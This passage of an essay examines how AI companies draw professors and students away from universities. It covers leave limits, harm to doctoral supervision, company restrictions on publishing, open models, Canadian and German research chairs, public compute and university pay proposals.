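Some academics who take leave to work at companies return to their universities, and others stay at the company. Akcigit and colleagues mention the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google's cloud business, as an example of the moves to companies that followed Hinton's. Li went back to Stanford in 2018 and helped to found the institute that publishes the AI Index, then co-founded a start-up in 2024. Levinstein was on leave at Anthropic and is now giving up a post at Illinois to stay at the company.

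Other leaves have not ended. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which he co-founded five years ago, is still on leave from a physics professorship at Johns Hopkins, according to the consulting firm BCG (2026). A university that extends such a leave keeps its link with an influential scientist, but the professor isn't teaching.

Stanford limits tenured professors to two years of unpaid leave in every seven for private-sector work but allows longer leaves for government jobs, The News International reports. Condoleezza Rice, a former provost, got an extended leave to serve as Secretary of State.

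A limit on leave forces professors to decide whether to return and lets the department know when it can start looking for a replacement, but it does not protect doctoral students very well. A professor who uses the whole allowance is present for five years and then away for two, while the median computing doctorate takes 5.7 years, so a doctorate of that length cannot fit between two leaves. On average, a student's supervisor would be away for about 1.6 years of it, and students who start at the wrong time would be without their supervisor for the full two years. The professor can still advise students from the company, but only in the time the company job allows.

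A limit on leave may also push out the professors it is meant to bring back. A professor who enjoys the company job has to choose at the end of the second year, and the company can raise its offer then. Comparing universities with strict and loose limits could show which get more professors back, and their personnel offices have the records needed.

Undergraduates are the first to notice when professors take leave. Students told The Atlantic that some courses had suddenly disappeared because the professor had taken leave to work at an AI company, according to 爱范儿. The university can't easily hire a permanent replacement because it is holding the professor's post open.

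Soule's own school, which is without Jones and Andrew Hall this year, is in an awkward position. Kristin Harlan, the dean's head of communications, disputed that such departures do harm and said that connections with industry complement the school's mission. In the summer Stanford signed an agreement to buy its students and professors access to Claude from Anthropic, where Jones is working. Soule says that the tools aren't enough for AI research and that the cost keeps rising.

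### Independent expertise

When a computer scientist moves to a company, the public loses papers and students lose a teacher. When an economist who studies AI's effect on jobs moves, the public may also lose someone who could judge the companies' claims, if the economist can no longer speak freely. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI and workers, told Tiku that there "isn't an endless bench of experts" who know the technology well and whom people trust. Kinder expects the new recruits to push for more data, and credits Anthropic with sharing data openly.

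Brad Carson, a former university president, says some academics who move to technology companies can't publish freely, and reports receiving policy papers that their new employers had told them not to publish. "If you go to work for Exxon", Carson said, the company won't let you write whatever you want about climate change. Carson wouldn't name the companies, so nobody can check the story. But Carson chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, and had no obvious reason to invent something that makes AI companies look bad.

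Companies can also influence people they haven't hired. Casper said that most of the people on one floor at MIT imagined working for Anthropic in the future, and that this can narrow what they choose to study and recommend. Counts of departures would not capture this effect. Casper has publicly promised never to work for a big technology company, but said it is hard to be "a fish who doesn't want to swim in water". Casper would accept money from AI companies if it came through a third party, because federal funding is so uncertain.

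The economist Bharat Chandar of Stanford and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas also decided against company jobs. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), they describe a "Silicon Tower" where knowledge of AI is collecting. People inside it work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. At OpenAI, the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. As professors and students leave for the companies, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

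If the best knowledge of AI is inside the companies, researchers who stay at universities keep their independence but know less, and are easier to dismiss as out of date. A researcher who takes a leave could in principle have both independence and inside knowledge, provided they return and are free to talk about what they saw.

The companies reply that their research gives the public more information. Google spokesperson Michael Appel said that society needs more data so decision makers can respond to what is happening. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that the company's research produces "better data for the world", even when the findings are bad news about AI. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, who is on leave from Duke University, argues that quick publication helps policymakers act while they still can.

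Economists at companies publish a lot, and some of that work would not exist if they had stayed at universities. But that doesn't answer Carson's complaint about the papers companies hold back. An outsider can't tell a company that publishes every result from one that publishes all but the worst few. A written right to publish in each economist's contract would be better evidence than a general promise.

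Even when companies share their data, the data can't answer some important questions. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May, pushed the company to share figures on how people use ChatGPT. At a summit in India, Mishkin told policymakers that these figures couldn't show whether an AI agent was about to replace an outsourced worker. Watching an employer redesign its whole workflow would show that, and an AI company is no better placed to do so than a university economist. This suggests that independent economists can still do important work without a company's data.

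Sometimes a researcher works for a company and advises the government at the same time. The Federal Reserve named Jones to a task force on AI in July, after Jones had joined Anthropic. Anthropic said that Jones serves as an independent expert. Jones knows as much about growth economics as before the move, but the Fed now has to decide how much weight to give the views of someone whose employer has a large stake in the task force's conclusions.

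### Open models and open software

Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, worries that the flow of leading researchers to companies with closed models will weaken the West in open AI, where it competes with Chinese models, 张 reports. Jain, for example, was working on reinforcement learning for small open models before going to Google DeepMind. This effect is hard to separate from the decisions of companies, which have released most of the large open models. The West can have strong open models with few professors if Meta or another rich company chooses to release them, but it then depends on that company continuing to find this worthwhile.

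University software projects take time as well as people. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, says the Berkeley laboratories behind Spark and Ray, two widely used systems for running programs across many computers, planned their work over five years. Justin Cappos of New York University has built five of the foundation's projects over more than a decade. A two-year leave partway through a project like these could end it, even if the professor comes back.

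Andy Konwinski, who became a billionaire partly through Databricks, a company that grew out of Spark, is now trying to persuade academics not to work for the biggest technology companies. Bratton reports that he wants to encourage academics to publish more open research. A donor can act faster than a government and may understand the researchers better. But Konwinski is also a founder of AI companies, and a few donors can support only a small part of a field in which individual companies spend billions.

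Switzerland has gone further with public money. Its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre built a language model, Apertus, and released its data and development process along with the finished model. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the model in Hugging Face's training playbook. Building it must have taught university staff some of the tacit knowledge that people usually have to join a company to get. It has also made those staff more attractive to companies, so they may still leave.

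### Research chairs and new posts

Canada and Germany pay for special professorships. In 2017 Canada gave CIFAR, a research organisation, C$125 million for a national AI strategy, and much of it went to the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Each chair holder gets several years of research funding and works with one of three institutes, in Toronto, Montreal or Edmonton. There are now more than a hundred chairs.

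The number of chairs doesn't measure how many people stayed because of them. Some holders would have stayed anyway, and holders can also work for companies. Doina Precup of McGill University, for instance, held a chair while running DeepMind's laboratory in Montreal. The chairs may well have encouraged joint appointments in Canada by giving professors a good reason to keep their university posts. A better test would compare where holders and people who narrowly missed a chair were working five years later.

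Germany's Humboldt professorships are for researchers who work abroad. Each provides up to €5 million over five years, and the university must plan how to keep the researcher afterwards. From 2020 the government funded up to 30 more in AI. A million euros a year is generous by university standards, but it has to cover the whole research group, and by Epoch AI's rough figures it is about what one ordinary researcher costs a leading AI company. The professorships probably do bring people to Germany, since that is a condition of the award, but many would come from universities in other countries, which then lose them.

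Universities may do better to spend the money on ordinary posts. CSET found that universities' failure to create enough posts explained the shortage of computing teachers better than poaching did. Johns Hopkins is now creating posts through a $2 billion, five-year institute for data science and AI, which is to enrol 750 doctoral students and hire more than 100 tenure-track professors. Anton Dahbura, who directs a security institute there, told Sternlicht that the professorships had drawn "hundreds" of applications. The same year, the university cut 2,000 workers after losing $800 million in federal funding.

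The applications are good evidence that plenty of qualified people still want to be professors, but not that the new institute adds to the number of professors in the country, because some of the people it hires will be leaving other universities. The doctoral places are a clearer gain. If each professor supervised seven or eight students, the institute would train people at about the rate of the nine-person groups described at the start, which most departments can't afford.

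The University of Wisconsin–Madison has just opened a College of Computing and Artificial Intelligence, its first new college in more than 40 years. Its dean, Remzi Arpaci-Dusseau, wants universities to be a "counterbalance" to industry (WisBusiness, *UW AI dean says universities should be ‘counterbalance’ to industry*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the college will help the university keep its researchers.

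### Public compute

Giving university researchers more computing power could keep some who might otherwise leave to get it. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation and other federal agencies began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers computing time, data and models, partly donated by companies. A government task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

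That comes to about $430 million a year. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a March 2026 Nature commentary by Schneier and Sanders, puts the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025, nearly 900 times as much, and its forecast for 2026 is $650 billion. In the early 1980s, by contrast, the NSF could bring a department's equipment close to industry's with a few million dollars.

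A university can't use public compute to keep a researcher who wants to train the largest models, but it could keep one whose question needs a hundred chips for a month. Most AI research doesn't involve models of the largest size. Professors also have one less reason to leave if their students have enough computing time and don't have to wait for it.

The effect of computing time on whether researchers stay at universities would be unusually easy to measure, because panels turn down some applicants. A study could compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff, as Miserocchi and colleagues did with conference papers, to see whether those who got computing time were later more likely to be at a university. This would need several years of follow-up, and the pilot is less than three years old.

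OpenAI plans to give 100,000 university researchers free access to its most advanced models and its coding tool, 爱范儿 reports. This could help biologists and mathematicians a great deal, but it is much less useful to researchers who study how models learn, because they need to train models and look inside them.

### Competing on something other than pay

Schneier and Sanders argue that universities should not join the bidding for AI researchers. They say the industry's enormous offers rest on the legend of the engineer who is worth ten others, whereas most important science comes from teams. They cite a study of papers published from 1900 to 2011 that found larger collaborations consistently had more impact. They also note that the average size of the teams Nobel laureates publish with has grown steadily.

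This argument is weaker than it looks, because science can be a team activity and still depend a lot on a few members of the team. Large teams could do better partly because the best scientists attract the most colleagues. Companies also don't hire stars to work alone. In Epoch AI's example, a superstar is valuable because they choose well among experiments that a large organisation then runs.

Their proposals are stronger than their argument about stars. They want universities to pay doctoral students and postdocs more and to limit pay growth for prominent professors. The people leaving universities are mostly under 40, so the money would go to the group with the highest exit rate. The pay gap is also smaller for the average leaver than for someone choosing between a postdoc and $1 million. In the payroll data, leavers' earnings rose by 63% more than those of people who moved between universities,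 and a university might close enough of that gap to persuade some people to stay.

Raising nine students' stipends from $40,000 to $50,000 would cost $90,000 a year, only about an eighth of what it costs to run the group. But a grant of fixed size would then pay for fewer students, and the number of new doctoral students is already falling.

Holding down the pay of the best-known professors is riskier, because companies want them most and a university that stops trying to keep them will probably lose more of them. Schneier and Sanders would answer that companies would outbid the university anyway, and that the money does more good elsewhere. They are surely right about the few people with offers in the tens of millions, but less clearly right about a professor whose offer is twice their current salary.

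They also want universities to make more of the freedom to publish, for which researchers accept salaries about 20% lower. By Birnbaum's figure, a $620,000 university job would then be as attractive as a $775,000 company job that allows no publishing. An average professor earns a quarter of $620,000, so the freedom to publish can't close the gap alone, though some people value it far more than average.

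The cheapest proposal is to change what counts towards promotion. Universities mostly reward papers and grants, and Schneier and Sanders propose also rewarding professors who advise governments, maintain open-source software or explain research to the public. A professor who spent three years on software that thousands of people use would then no longer be risking their career. Curtis reported much the same problem with experimental systems in 1982.
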